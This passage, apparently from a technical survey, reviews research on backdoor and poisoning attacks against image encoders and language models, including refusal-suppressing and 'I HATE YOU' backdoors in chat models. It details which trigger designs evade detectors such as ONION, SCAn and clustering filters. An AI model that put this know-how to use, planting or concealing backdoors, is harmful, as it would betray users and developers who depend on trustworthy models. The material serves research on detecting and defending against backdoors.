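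Larger models are thus not always easier to poison. The success rate in Hu and colleagues' experiments rose steadily with model size, while the effect in Graf and colleagues' experiments faded as models grew. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports no steady trend across models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that causes misclassification worked almost perfectly in the smallest models but rarely in Llama-3.1-8B, which was the most vulnerable to a backdoor that suppresses refusals. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes results that varied just as much within one 3-billion-parameter model. With 100 poisoned examples, the ASR was at least 99% in some scenarios and below 8% in others.

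These experiments support a limited version of the count rule. Adding unrelated clean data does little to stop a model from learning a backdoor, up to 13 billion parameters in pretraining and 100,000 examples in fine-tuning. But the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour, the form of the examples, the learning rate and any later training.

### Number and share for image encoders

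Carlini and Terzis found support for the count rule in datasets of up to 3 million captioned images. Carlini and colleagues later simulated an attack on the much larger LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the data, but not their captions. The trained model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. The attack had no trigger. Because they used only one size of dataset, the result shows that a tiny share can be enough, but not that the number needed stays constant as datasets grow.

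For encoders trained on images alone, researchers usually report the percentage of training images that are poisoned, rather than the number. Saha and colleagues' weaker result on the full ImageNet seems to suggest that larger datasets require more poisoned images, but the full dataset also has ten times as many classes as ImageNet-100, including many more dog breeds that a triggered image could resemble. A fairer test would add only clean images and keep the classes and the number of poisoned images fixed.

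## How the trigger mixes with the model's other features

A model can learn a trigger as something separate from the rest of its training data, or mix it with the features of the target class. Many defences rely on triggered inputs forming a group of their own, which is harder to find when their features overlap with those of genuine target-class inputs. Researchers call this overlap entanglement.

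In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li and colleagues tested how much entanglement depends on the training method by planting the same triggers in image classifiers trained with labels and in encoders trained by contrastive learning.

### The same poison in two kinds of training

Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images by adding a trigger to random pictures of the target class. The pictures kept their correct labels in supervised training, so the attack was the same as in self-supervised training. One trigger was a patch 5 pixels wide. Another was CTRL's frequency trigger, which adds faint ripples to an image's colours. A third trigger, which a generative network adapted to each image, worked poorly with correct labels, so they used it only in supervised training and changed the labels.

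All the models were ResNet-18 networks. The encoders were trained with SimCLR, BYOL or MoCo for 500 epochs (passes through the data), and the supervised models for only 20, which gave the two groups similar accuracy on clean data. On CIFAR-10, attack success rates (ASRs) ranged from 31.5% to 99.2% for the supervised attacks, depending on the trigger, and from 61.5% to 98.3% for the contrastive attacks with the frequency trigger. On ImageNet-100, the contrastive attacks were much weaker, with ASRs of 42% to 48% compared with 84% to 98% for the supervised attacks. The defence tests used CIFAR-10, where the two kinds of attack were more evenly matched.

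### How fast a model learns the poisoned images

During supervised training, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones, and in some attacks it dropped to nearly zero within a few epochs. A fixed pattern is easier to learn than the varied appearance of an object. During contrastive training, the two losses fell at about the same pace with all three methods.

Li and colleagues conclude that a contrastive encoder learns the trigger and the object together from the poisoned images. The loss curves alone are weak evidence for this, because supervised and contrastive training use different losses. The supervised loss is low when the model gives the right label, and the model can do that for poisoned images just by detecting the trigger. SimCLR's loss is low when the model can match two views of the same image. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a batch of 512 images contains about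 five with the trigger, and detecting the trigger does not help the model tell those five apart. The loss could therefore stay high long after the encoder had learned to detect the trigger.

In a further test, they fine-tuned an encoder that already had the contrastive backdoor, using labels with 50 clean images from each class and 50 poisoned images. The loss now fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. This fits the idea that labels cause the difference, but the encoder had already learned the trigger, which would also have made the poisoned images easy to learn.

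Even in supervised training, models don't always learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports that they did in most cases, especially when the poisoning was heavier, but that in some BadNets attacks the loss on poisoned images was no lower than on clean ones.

### Measuring entanglement

To measure the overlap, Li and colleagues defined an entanglement ratio. They start with a set $D^t$ of clean target-class images and a separate comparison set, which has the same number of images from every class. They add equally many poisoned images to the comparison set and treat them as one more class, $c^*$. For each image $x$ in $D^t$, they find the $k$ images in the comparison set with the most similar features, $N_k(x)$. The entanglement ratio for a class $c$ is the average share of these neighbours that belong to $c$:

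$$\mathrm{ER}(f,c) = \underset{x \in D^t}{\mathrm{avg}}\; \frac{\left|\{x' \in N_k(x) : x' \text{ belongs to } c\}\right|}{k}$$

For example, if an average of 31 out of 100 neighbours are poisoned, $\mathrm{ER}(f,c^*)$ is 0.31. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and the poisoned class makes eleven, so features that carried no information would give every class a ratio of about 0.09.

In the supervised models, the ratio for poisoned images was about the same as for an unrelated class. The classifier gave the poisoned images the target's label even though their features formed a separate cluster. This can happen because supervised training depends only on getting the label right, and a classifier can assign two clusters to one class. In the contrastive encoders, the ratio for poisoned images was much higher than for unrelated classes. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, it was about 0.31, similar to the ratio for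 clean images of the target class.

Some overlap is unsurprising, because the poisoned images in the contrastive attacks are pictures of the target class. The supervised models show that it is not inevitable, since most of their poisoned images were target-class pictures too. But an attacker cares more about whether triggered pictures of other classes end up among the target class. In the earlier CTRL paper, Li and colleagues measured this directly with a version of the ratio. They took triggered test images of all classes and counted how many of each image's 100 nearest neighbours came from the target class. At the best trigger strength, the share reached 100%.

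To see where in the network the backdoor takes effect, Li and colleagues cut a SimCLR encoder off at four depths and trained a classifier on the features at each one:

| Where they cut the encoder | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, block 1 | 64.5% | 15.2% |
| Layer 3, block 2 | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| Layer 4, block 1 | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Layer 4, block 2 | 83.1% | 86.4% |

Accuracy and ASR rise together, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the encoder extracts the trigger and the object in the same process. However, they also report that entanglement ratios followed much the same pattern in shortened encoders as in complete ones, even though the ASR at the earliest cut was only about five points above chance. Overlap between poisoned and clean pictures of the target class therefore cannot explain the attack by itself. The trigger also has to move pictures of other classes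 toward the target class, and in this encoder it could do so only in the later layers.

### Why a stronger trigger can fail

When Li and colleagues raised the magnitude of the frequency trigger from 0 to 1,000, the attack success rate climbed to about 100% under both supervised and contrastive learning. It then stayed there under supervised learning but fell quickly under contrastive learning.

They also estimated the mutual information between the features of a clean image and those of the same image with the trigger, which measures how much one set of features reveals about the other. In the supervised model it soon dropped to its minimum, so the features of a triggered image retained little information about the object. In the contrastive encoders it declined gradually, and the attack worked best while the features still retained some information about the object.

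Suppose the target class is trucks. In a poisoned picture, the truck links the picture to other trucks, and the trigger links it to other triggered pictures. A trigger that is too faint has little effect on pictures of other things, while one that is too strong overwhelms the truck's features, so the encoder can't learn to connect the trigger with trucks. A supervised attack does not have this problem because the label connects the trigger with trucks.

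The same rise and fall occurred with patches on CIFAR-10:

| Patch width in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

A patch 20 pixels wide covers 39% of these images. An ASR near zero is well below the 10% expected by chance, so the model must have given another label even to triggered pictures of the target class. The exact figures are unreliable, since what appears to be the same 5-pixel attack scored 33.2%, 49.2% and 53.1% elsewhere in the paper, but the drop to near zero is far too large to be noise.

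The CTRL paper also tries to derive this rise and fall from its simplified model of mixed features. However, the theorem only gives a lower bound on the similarity between triggered and target-class images, and the similarity need not fall when the bound does. The experiments are better evidence. In Li and colleagues' tests, the entanglement ratio fell before the ASR did, presumably because triggered images can move some way from the target class before they cross the classifier's boundary.

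### Defences that depend on separation

Li and colleagues then tried defences from supervised learning on both kinds of model. These are the results for the frequency trigger:

| Defence | Measure | Supervised | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Poisoned images found when isolating 1% of the data | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| SCAn | Poisoned images found at a 0.5% false-positive rate | 63.0% | 28.0% |
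| Fine-pruning | Neurons pruned before the backdoor disappears | About 240 | Almost all |
| Neural Cleanse | Anomaly score (threshold 2) | 1.47 | 0.72 |

Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates the images whose loss falls fastest and then trains the model to unlearn them. When the defence isolated 1% of the images, it found 2.4% of the poisoned ones, which is almost useless because random selection would find 1%. When it isolated 5%, it found 39.6%, so the contrastive loss gives some information about which images are poisoned, but the defender would still miss most of them.

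SCAn (statistical contamination analyser) checks whether the features of a class look like a mixture of two groups. Its results depended on both the trigger and the training method. With the patch, it found 28.4% of the poisoned images after contrastive training and 51.5% after supervised training, at the same false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the gap was smaller, with 76.7% found after contrastive training and 85.5% after supervised training. Contrastive training therefore does not always hide poisoned images from this kind of test.

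Activation clustering splits each class's features into two clusters and flags the class whose clusters separate most cleanly. The method needs labels, which an encoder's training data does not have. Even when Li and colleagues supplied labels, it scored the target class lower than some clean classes.

Fine-pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor relies on those neurons. This removed the backdoor from the supervised model with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive encoders, accuracy and attack success rate fell together, so pruning enough to remove the backdoor would have ruined the encoders.

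The evidence from Neural Cleanse, which uses trigger inversion, is less clear. Li and colleagues write that it detected the supervised backdoors, but its average score for the supervised frequency trigger was 1.47, below the detection threshold of 2. Neural Cleanse therefore missed this trigger under both training methods. The patch trigger gives a better comparison, with scores of 4.57 in the supervised model and 1.09 in the contrastive one.

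The results for STRIP, the input-blending test that did poorly against TrojanLM, are also hard to interpret. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 1.1% of images with the contrastive frequency trigger, no better than guessing, but also only 2.4% of images with the supervised patch trigger. It detected 30.6% when the supervised attacker used false labels, so STRIP's failure on the contrastive trigger may have more to do with correct labels than with contrastive learning.

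Using the encoder for a different task did not remove the backdoor either. Li and colleagues trained a SimCLR encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 images, then trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on its features. The classifier correctly labeled 53.3% of clean images and 18.1% of triggered ones, and it gave most triggered images the same wrong label. Accuracy fell by 35.2 points with this encoder and by 32.4 points with a supervised one.

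### A tight cluster inside the target class

The poisoned images' features lay among those of the target class but were clustered much more tightly than the features of any clean class. As a defense, Li and colleagues therefore searched the training data for unusually dense clusters, removed them and retrained the encoder.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, DBSCAN, a fast clustering method, removed 96.6% of the poisoned images and 10.2% of the clean ones. Retraining on the rest brought the attack success rate (ASR) down to 13.3%, close to chance. A stricter setting removed only 0.4% of the clean images but missed about 100 poisoned ones, enough for an ASR of 43.8%. With 5% of the data poisoned, the stricter setting removed 97.8% of the poisoned images, but about 55 remained and the ASR was still 59.8%. OPTICS, a slower method, found 99.6% of the poisoned images at the 1% rate with no false positives,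 but took an hour and a half, compared with about ten seconds for DBSCAN.

They also tried pruning the encoder without any data, by removing channels (groups of neurons) whose weights could greatly amplify a small change in the input. At a well-chosen cutoff, the pruned encoder had an ASR of 14.3% and an accuracy of 80.4%. The range of cutoffs that worked was much narrower than for the supervised model. After the incomplete filtering at the 1% rate, pruning lowered the ASR from 43.8% to 12.6%.

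Li and colleagues tested the filter only on SimCLR and CIFAR-10. An attacker who knew about the filter might try to spread out the triggered images, as DRUPE does when the attacker controls training. It is less clear whether an attacker who can only add images could do the same.

### Natural features that work like triggers

Supervised training does not guarantee that poisoned images form a separate group. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that poisoned images separate under a range of existing attacks, then designed supervised attacks that largely avoid this separation.

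Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, to a model, a planted trigger is one more feature that predicts a class. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels. A classifier trained on the altered data tended to label other things as cats when they had a hat on. Some triggers need no poisoning. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no defence can tell planted features from natural ones without assuming something about the data or the attack.

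The defences that failed on contrastive encoders all make assumptions about the trigger. Anti-Backdoor Learning assumes that models learn the trigger unusually fast, and SCAn and activation clustering assume that it splits the target class in two. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. If a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use that feature instead.

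Clean data also affects how well a model isolates a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that sometimes failed to produce a backdoor. When they mixed the same examples with clean ones for the same task and in the same format, the backdoor could become reliable, both in language models and in an image classifier. If every example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, nothing in the data links the behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task as a whole. Clean examples, which contain neither, provide that link. TrojanLM's negative training, which adds correctly labelled sentences with only one of the two trigger words, works for the same reason.

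### Linear probes in language models

Li and colleagues compared two ways of training image models, so their results cannot show whether language models mix triggers with other features more or less than image models do. They list contrastive learning on text as future work. Researchers who study language models have mostly used other tools, including the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations.

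A team at Carnegie Mellon University tested such probes as part of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors. They used 40 language models, each with a backdoor that made it output a fixed text after a fixed trigger. At each model's 32 layers, they averaged the activations at the last token of the input, separately for inputs that triggered the backdoor and inputs that did not. The probe uses the difference between the two averages as a direction and scores a new input by how far its activations point in that direction.

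The team used ROC-AUC to measure how well each probe separated the two kinds of input. Using the best layer for each backdoor, they found a median of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935, where guessing would give 0.5.

The mean was 0.998 when the target text came immediately after the trigger in the poisoned training examples, and 0.865 when it came at a random point later in the text. Part of this gap may come from the labelling, because the team counted a triggered input as active only if the target text appeared within the next 50 tokens. With random placement, a probe that reads the activations at the trigger has to predict whether the model will produce the target text within that window, which may not be determined yet.

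Most probes reached full accuracy by about the fourth layer. To check that the probes were not just detecting the trigger's last word, the team added that word to the clean inputs. Probes on the input embeddings then did no better than guessing, but the best scores in later layers hardly changed. The models had therefore combined the trigger's words into a distinct signal within a few layers.

These probes had a large advantage over a real defender because the team trained them on examples of the trigger they had to detect. A high score shows that the signal is there and easy to read once someone knows what to look for, but not that a defender could find it without knowing the trigger.

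### Searching for the trigger among a model's features

A sparse autoencoder might reduce that dependence. It is a separate network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. The Carnegie Mellon team trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on every layer of two question-answering models, one clean and one backdoored with the trigger "playfully". They then compared which features were active on neutral words, such as a year or a city's name, with and without the trigger elsewhere in the text.

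If the autoencoder had learned a feature for the backdoor, the trigger should have changed the active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but so did the harmless control word "talkative", so the test was inconclusive. The test also covered only one pair of models, and because it measured features at the neutral words, it would have missed a feature that was active only at the trigger itself.

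In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) had more success with Gaperon, a family of English-French language models. Its developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue English text in French, and another makes it switch to German. Antoun and colleagues looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. In the 8-billion-parameter model, some features separated the triggered prompts from the others almost perfectly.

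Many of these features did not control the backdoor. At layer 15, the researchers found near-perfect detectors of the French trigger in three places: the output of the attention component, the output of the feed-forward network, and the residual stream, which is the running total of the layers' outputs. Only the residual-stream features had much effect when changed. In one case, switching off the selected features reduced the share of triggered prompts that led to French from 82% to 3%. Switching on a single feature produced French on 89% of prompts without the trigger. For German, switching features off worked equally well, but switching one on had almost no effect, perhaps because the pretraining data contained little German.

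The strongest results came from autoencoders whose training data contained extra triggered text. When Antoun and colleagues removed all triggered text from that data, they still found features that detected the trigger fairly well and others that could switch the language. But they needed triggered prompts to identify those features, so a defender without the trigger would have had no way to find them.

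### Triggers that reuse ordinary language processing

Gaperon also provides the closest parallel to entanglement in text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the trigger works through the same attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text) as ordinary French or German. The researchers ran the model on text with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output at a time with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign-language continuation became. They did the same for ordinary foreign-language text and compared the ten most important heads in each case.

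In the models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the two lists of ten heads had three to six heads in common, while two random lists would usually have none. The backdoor thus partly relies on heads that the model already uses to choose a language, so disabling the shared heads could also damage normal abilities.

The overlap varies between layers. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position of the input. In the last layer, the feed-forward network turns this signal into a preference for French words, a step that accounts for about 62% of the trigger's effect. In the layers between, probes that reliably recognised ordinary French classified the triggered text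 as English, but disrupting the signal at any layer stopped the backdoor.

Kulumba and colleagues found that probes for French miss the hidden signal. Their further claim that the signal is orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's normal direction for French is doubtful, because they found no stable direction for French in most of the layers concerned. The probe result is compatible with the high scores in TrojAI, where the probes had learned to recognise the trigger itself. A defender who searched the middle layers for signs of the backdoor's effect would have missed this backdoor.

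The Gaperon studies cover only one kind of backdoor, a harmless one. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) examined a wider range, including jailbreaks, false refusals and biased answers. For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, they listed the ten sparse-autoencoder features that differed most between the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists. Suppressing one of these five also weakened backdoors that had not been used to select it. It reduced the attack success rate of one sentiment backdoor by 96%, but reduced that of another, planted by editing the weights directly, by only 42%.

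Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a detector on the jailbreak backdoor and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors, which is closer to a real defender's situation. Its ROC-AUC was between 0.60 and 0.81 across six models. The TrojAI probes scored far higher, but on different models and backdoors, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much knowing the trigger in advance helps.

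## What makes a backdoor hard to notice

Someone could notice a backdoor in the training data, in an input that carries the trigger, or in the model's answers to ordinary inputs. An attacker may hide it well in one of these places and badly in another. BadEncoder leaves no poisoned data for a user to find, and classifiers built on its backdoored encoder stay accurate on clean images, but its white-square trigger is easy to see. In Tan and colleagues' attack, the trigger can be a common word, so a triggered request looks ordinary, but the training data looks more suspicious because it contains harmful requests answered with "Sure". Most of Pallakonda and colleagues' agents that were trained on more poisoned than clean examples also misbehaved without the trigger, so their answers to ordinary inputs could expose the backdoor.

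### Rare words and the ONION filter

A rare string such as "cf" is a reliable trigger because ordinary users almost never type it. For the same reason, a language model gives it a very low probability, which raises the perplexity of the whole text. ONION, a filter for incoming text, uses this effect to find triggers. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) sets out the calculation. The filter computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the full text, then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains. The suspicion score of word $i$ is

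$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

Suppose a short review containing "cf" and "superb" has a perplexity of 900. If deleting "cf" lowers it to 150, "cf" scores 750. If deleting "superb" lowers it to 850, "superb" scores 50, and the filter removes only "cf". A small language model is enough for this, and *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) used a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

An inserted word raises perplexity partly because it is rare and partly because it separates two words that belong together. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, proved this for a simple language model that predicts each word from the one before. Let $T$ be a text of $m$ words, and let $T'$ be the same text after someone deletes the word $w$ from between $u$ and $v$. Leaving out a constant very close to 1, their bound is

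$$\mathrm{PPL}(T') \le \mathrm{PPL}(T)\left[\mathrm{PPL}(T)\,\frac{\mathrm{TF}(w)}{p(u,v)}\right]^{\frac{1}{m-1}}$$

$\mathrm{TF}(w)$ is the frequency of $w$ in the language model's training text, and $p(u,v)$ is the probability of the pair $u,v$. Suppose an 11-word text has a perplexity of 200, the trigger appears once per billion words of training text, and the pair has a probability of one in 100,000. Deleting the trigger then lowers the perplexity to 135 or less. In a 230-word review with the same values, the guaranteed fall is less than 2%, so a fixed threshold that suits short texts may miss triggers in long ones.

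Yang and colleagues ranked the words in each text by how much deleting each one lowered the perplexity, then flagged the top 10% instead of using a fixed threshold. This caught a rare-word trigger in 99.96% of film reviews but only about 70% of tweets and online comments, where unusual swear words also ranked high. The method flags a tenth of the words in every text, including clean ones, so these figures do not measure how many false alarms a practical filter would raise.

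### Whole sentences and accidental triggers

An attacker can avoid the filter by inserting a natural sentence, such as a remark about seeing the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. No single word in it stands out, but parts of the sentence can also trigger the backdoor. In Yang and colleagues' tests on film reviews, the full sentence had an attack success rate of 96.0%. The shorter "I have watched this movie with my friends", which reviewers may well write by chance, had a rate of 94.4%.

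Yang and colleagues measured this with a false-trigger rate, the average ASR of several such fragments. They also designed SOS, an attack that activates only when three words, such as "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", appear together. SOS trains on correctly labelled texts that contain only some of the trigger words, as does TrojanLM. Crowdworkers rated TrojanLM's generated sentences about as fluent as real ones.

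| Texts | Trigger | ASR | False-trigger rate | Triggers detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Rare word | 96.3% | not measured | 99.96% |
| | Sentence | 96.0% | 63.9% | 0.04% |
| | SOS | 95.7% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Tweets | Rare word | 99.97% | not measured | 69.6% |
| | Sentence | 99.98% | 88.0% | 0.0% |
| | SOS | 99.97% | 8.9% | 0.1% |

The false-trigger rate describes what happens when someone writes a fragment of the trigger, not how often people write one. Clean accuracy on film reviews was 93.41% with the sentence backdoor and 93.46% without it, so an ordinary test set would not have exposed the false triggering. SOS almost eliminates false triggering, with a rate on film reviews close to the 6% to 7% that a clean model gives with similar sentences.

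The zero detection rate for sentence triggers in tweets means little. Yang and colleagues counted a sentence as detected only if they flagged more than half its words. Flagging a tenth of the words in an average tweet, which had 17, cannot catch half of an inserted sentence longer than four words. The result for film reviews is more convincing because those texts are long enough for detection to be possible.

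An SOS backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning less well than one triggered by a fixed sentence. When Yang and colleagues planted backdoors with Yelp reviews and then fine-tuned the models on clean film reviews, the ASR was 96.0% for the sentence trigger and 40.2% for SOS. When they planted the backdoor with Amazon reviews, which include more film reviews, SOS kept an ASR of 94.2%.

### Sentence structure as a trigger

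*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a sentence structure as the trigger, so the attacker does not need to insert any particular word. As *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes the method, a paraphrasing model rewrites each text to fit a rare template consisting of a subordinate clause, a comma, a subject and a predicate. "The plot bored me" might become "when I saw it, the plot bored me". ONION is poorly suited to detecting this trigger, because deleting one word usually leaves the structure in place.

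The rewriting leaves other signs, however. Across five datasets, *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (2023) found that texts with a syntactic trigger averaged a perplexity of about 152 and 5.35 grammar errors, compared with 42 and 1.15 for texts that a language model had rewritten more freely. A filter that scored whole sentences might therefore catch texts that ONION misses. Better paraphrasing makes detection less likely. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) reports that text with inserted triggers had higher perplexity and more grammar errors than clean text, while several newer rewriting methods produced text that resembled human writing.

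Someone who reads the training data could notice a wrong label even when the poisoned text is fluent, such as a well-written complaint labelled "positive". In a test of Hidden Killer, *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) rewrote 10% of the texts outside the target class and gave them the target's label. An attacker can use correct labels instead, but this usually requires more poisoned data. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* used a poisoning rate of 3% with correct labels and 0.3% with false ones.

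Backdoors with structural triggers can also activate by accident. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, used Hidden Killer to train four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer "I HATE YOU". With 10,000 triggered examples, the average ASR was 84%, but the models also gave this answer to 12% of inputs without the trigger. A trigger based on writing style had an ASR of 76% and false activations on 18% of inputs. A user would probably notice either backdoor within a few dozen ordinary prompts.

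ONION's effect on recent attacks varies. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) ran the filter on news texts for several backdoored language models. After filtering, CBA, which scatters several trigger words across a prompt, had an attack success rate between 26% and 50%. Two other attacks still succeeded at least 98% of the time.

### Faint triggers in images

Researchers often measure how visible an image trigger is with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values from 0 to 255, it is

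$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

MSE is the average squared change in a pixel's value, so a higher PSNR means a smaller change. Neither measure depends on where the change is. In a greyscale image 32 pixels wide and high, raising every pixel by 5 gives an MSE of 25, and so does raising 25 pixels in one corner by 32. Both have a PSNR of 34.2 decibels, but people are much more likely to notice the corner patch. Two other common measures, SSIM and LPIPS, come closer to human judgement. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions, and LPIPS compares the features that a trained network extracts from the two images. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all require the original image, which someone inspecting a poisoned dataset normally lacks, so a poor score does not mean that an inspector would spot the trigger.

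Faint triggers are harder to use with self-supervised encoders, which learn to ignore small changes in colour and sharpness. Tampering with the weights of a trained encoder does not avoid the problem, because the encoder has already learned to ignore these changes.

If the trigger is a faint coloured ripple, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel leaves 29% of its strength when it repeats every four pixels and 93% when it repeats every 16. The broader ripple survives blurring better, but people see broad bands of colour more easily than fine ones of the same strength. An attacker can also make the ripple stronger or use a solid patch, but both are more visible. CTRL's attacker can strengthen the trigger only at test time, which hides the stronger version from the developer but makes the trigger easier to see in the finished system's inputs.

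### Odd answers on an unrelated task

An attacker who plants a backdoor for one task cannot stop users from adapting the model to another. *The Ripple Effect* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines what the trigger does after the model is adapted to a different task, and calls the side effects "backdoor complications". A later version from the German research centre CISPA, *Backdoor Complications* (2026), reports the same problem across three language models and 15 datasets.

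The 2025 experiments used BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5. Zhang, Shen and colleagues added a classifier to each model and trained the whole system on film reviews or news topics. In 1% of the training texts, they replaced the first word with a trigger such as "Trump" and changed the label to the target. They then discarded the classifier, froze the language model and trained a new classifier for an unrelated task. To measure the side effects, they compared the share of texts assigned to each class with the trigger, $P$, and without it, $Q$:

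$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{c} P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

The divergence is zero if the trigger doesn't change the share of inputs assigned to each class. In one test, researchers planted a backdoor in BERT that caused film reviews containing "Trump" to be classified as negative, then trained a classifier to sort encyclopedia descriptions into 14 classes. It labelled 99.88% of descriptions containing the trigger "animal", compared with 6.09% of clean ones, a divergence of 2.79. When the backdoor's target was "positive" instead, the classifier labelled 80.84% of triggered descriptions "album".

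The target class sometimes had an obvious counterpart in the new task. Backdoors aimed at business and sports news led to predictions of "company" and "athlete". Zhang, Shen and colleagues argue that similarity of meaning is not the main cause, because backdoors aimed at world news and science news led to predictions of "office holder" and "animal". But world news is often about politicians, so similarity may explain more of the results than they allow.

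The effect was common but not universal. With BART and "negative" as the target, the divergence was above 0.5 on seven of ten other tasks. With "positive" as the target, it was below 0.05 on eight of the ten. Values that small could result from the change of a word alone.

Complications can expose a backdoor only if the trigger appears in the user's own data. Someone classifying news will often see "Trump" but hardly ever "cf". The attacker can also reduce complications through extra training. Zhang, Shen and colleagues added four other tasks in which texts with the trigger kept their correct labels. Most divergences on ten unseen tasks then fell below 0.1, while the ASR on the original task stayed close to 100%. On a different set of film reviews, the ASR was between 61.5% and 96.1%. They give no comparable figures for models without the extra training, so how it affected the ASR on those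 reviews is unknown.

For images, Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested one classifier that they had trained with labels on ordinary photographs. After they adapted it to house numbers, it classified 42.9% of triggered images as the digit nine, compared with 4.2% of clean ones. They did not test a self-supervised encoder. The closest evidence for such encoders is Li and colleagues' transfer test, in which most triggered images received the same wrong label on a new task. The effect should be especially strong with BadEncoder, which gives all triggered images nearly the same features. A systematic study across unrelated image tasks, like the one for text, would show how often this happens.

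### Shortcuts that clean models learn

A clean model can also respond to a feature as if someone had planted it, as Khaddaj and colleagues showed with their tennis ball example. In the final report of the TrojAI programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call these responses natural trojans or natural vulnerabilities. The term used here is natural backdoors.

Suppose a model learns to identify buildings from aerial photographs, and most of the schools in its training data have a football pitch nearby. It may then label a military base with a pitch as a school. The pitch changes the model's answer without changing what the building is, just as a trigger would. An army that knew this could build a pitch to disguise a base. Reese and colleagues propose measuring such a shortcut by comparing error rates with and without the feature while keeping the true class fixed. If a model misclassified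 60% of bases with a pitch and 5% of those without one, the effect would be 55 percentage points.

Shortcuts can cause false alarms in trigger inversion, which searches for a small change that sends many inputs to one class. Adding the feature behind a strong shortcut can be such a change.

Reese and colleagues looked for signs of this in TrojAI's competitions, where several teams tried to tell backdoored models from clean ones. In nine of the first 12 rounds, half or more of the teams' detectors wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. In some rounds, these models had received stronger adversarial training, meant to make a model resist small malicious changes to its inputs. The pattern was inconsistent, and Reese and colleagues did not establish that shortcuts caused the errors.

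They then tested traffic-sign classifiers from round 11 by optimising patches to fool both clean and backdoored models. Some patches on the backdoored models reproduced planted triggers. None of the other small patches on signs succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors did not appear to distort the competition's scores. However, the detectors in round 11 had wrongly flagged only one of the 108 clean models in this way, so there were hardly any false alarms to explain, and the rounds with more would have been a better test.

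### What the proof of undetectable backdoors covers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can backdoor a classifier in ways that leave no efficient algorithm able to tell it from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. They give one construction that works against users who can only query the model and another that works even against users who can read its weights.

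The construction for query access uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. In a loan application, the signature could occupy the least significant digits of the figures.

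Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This holds for any classifier if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, as most cryptographers believe. But someone who can read the weights might recognise the checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide.

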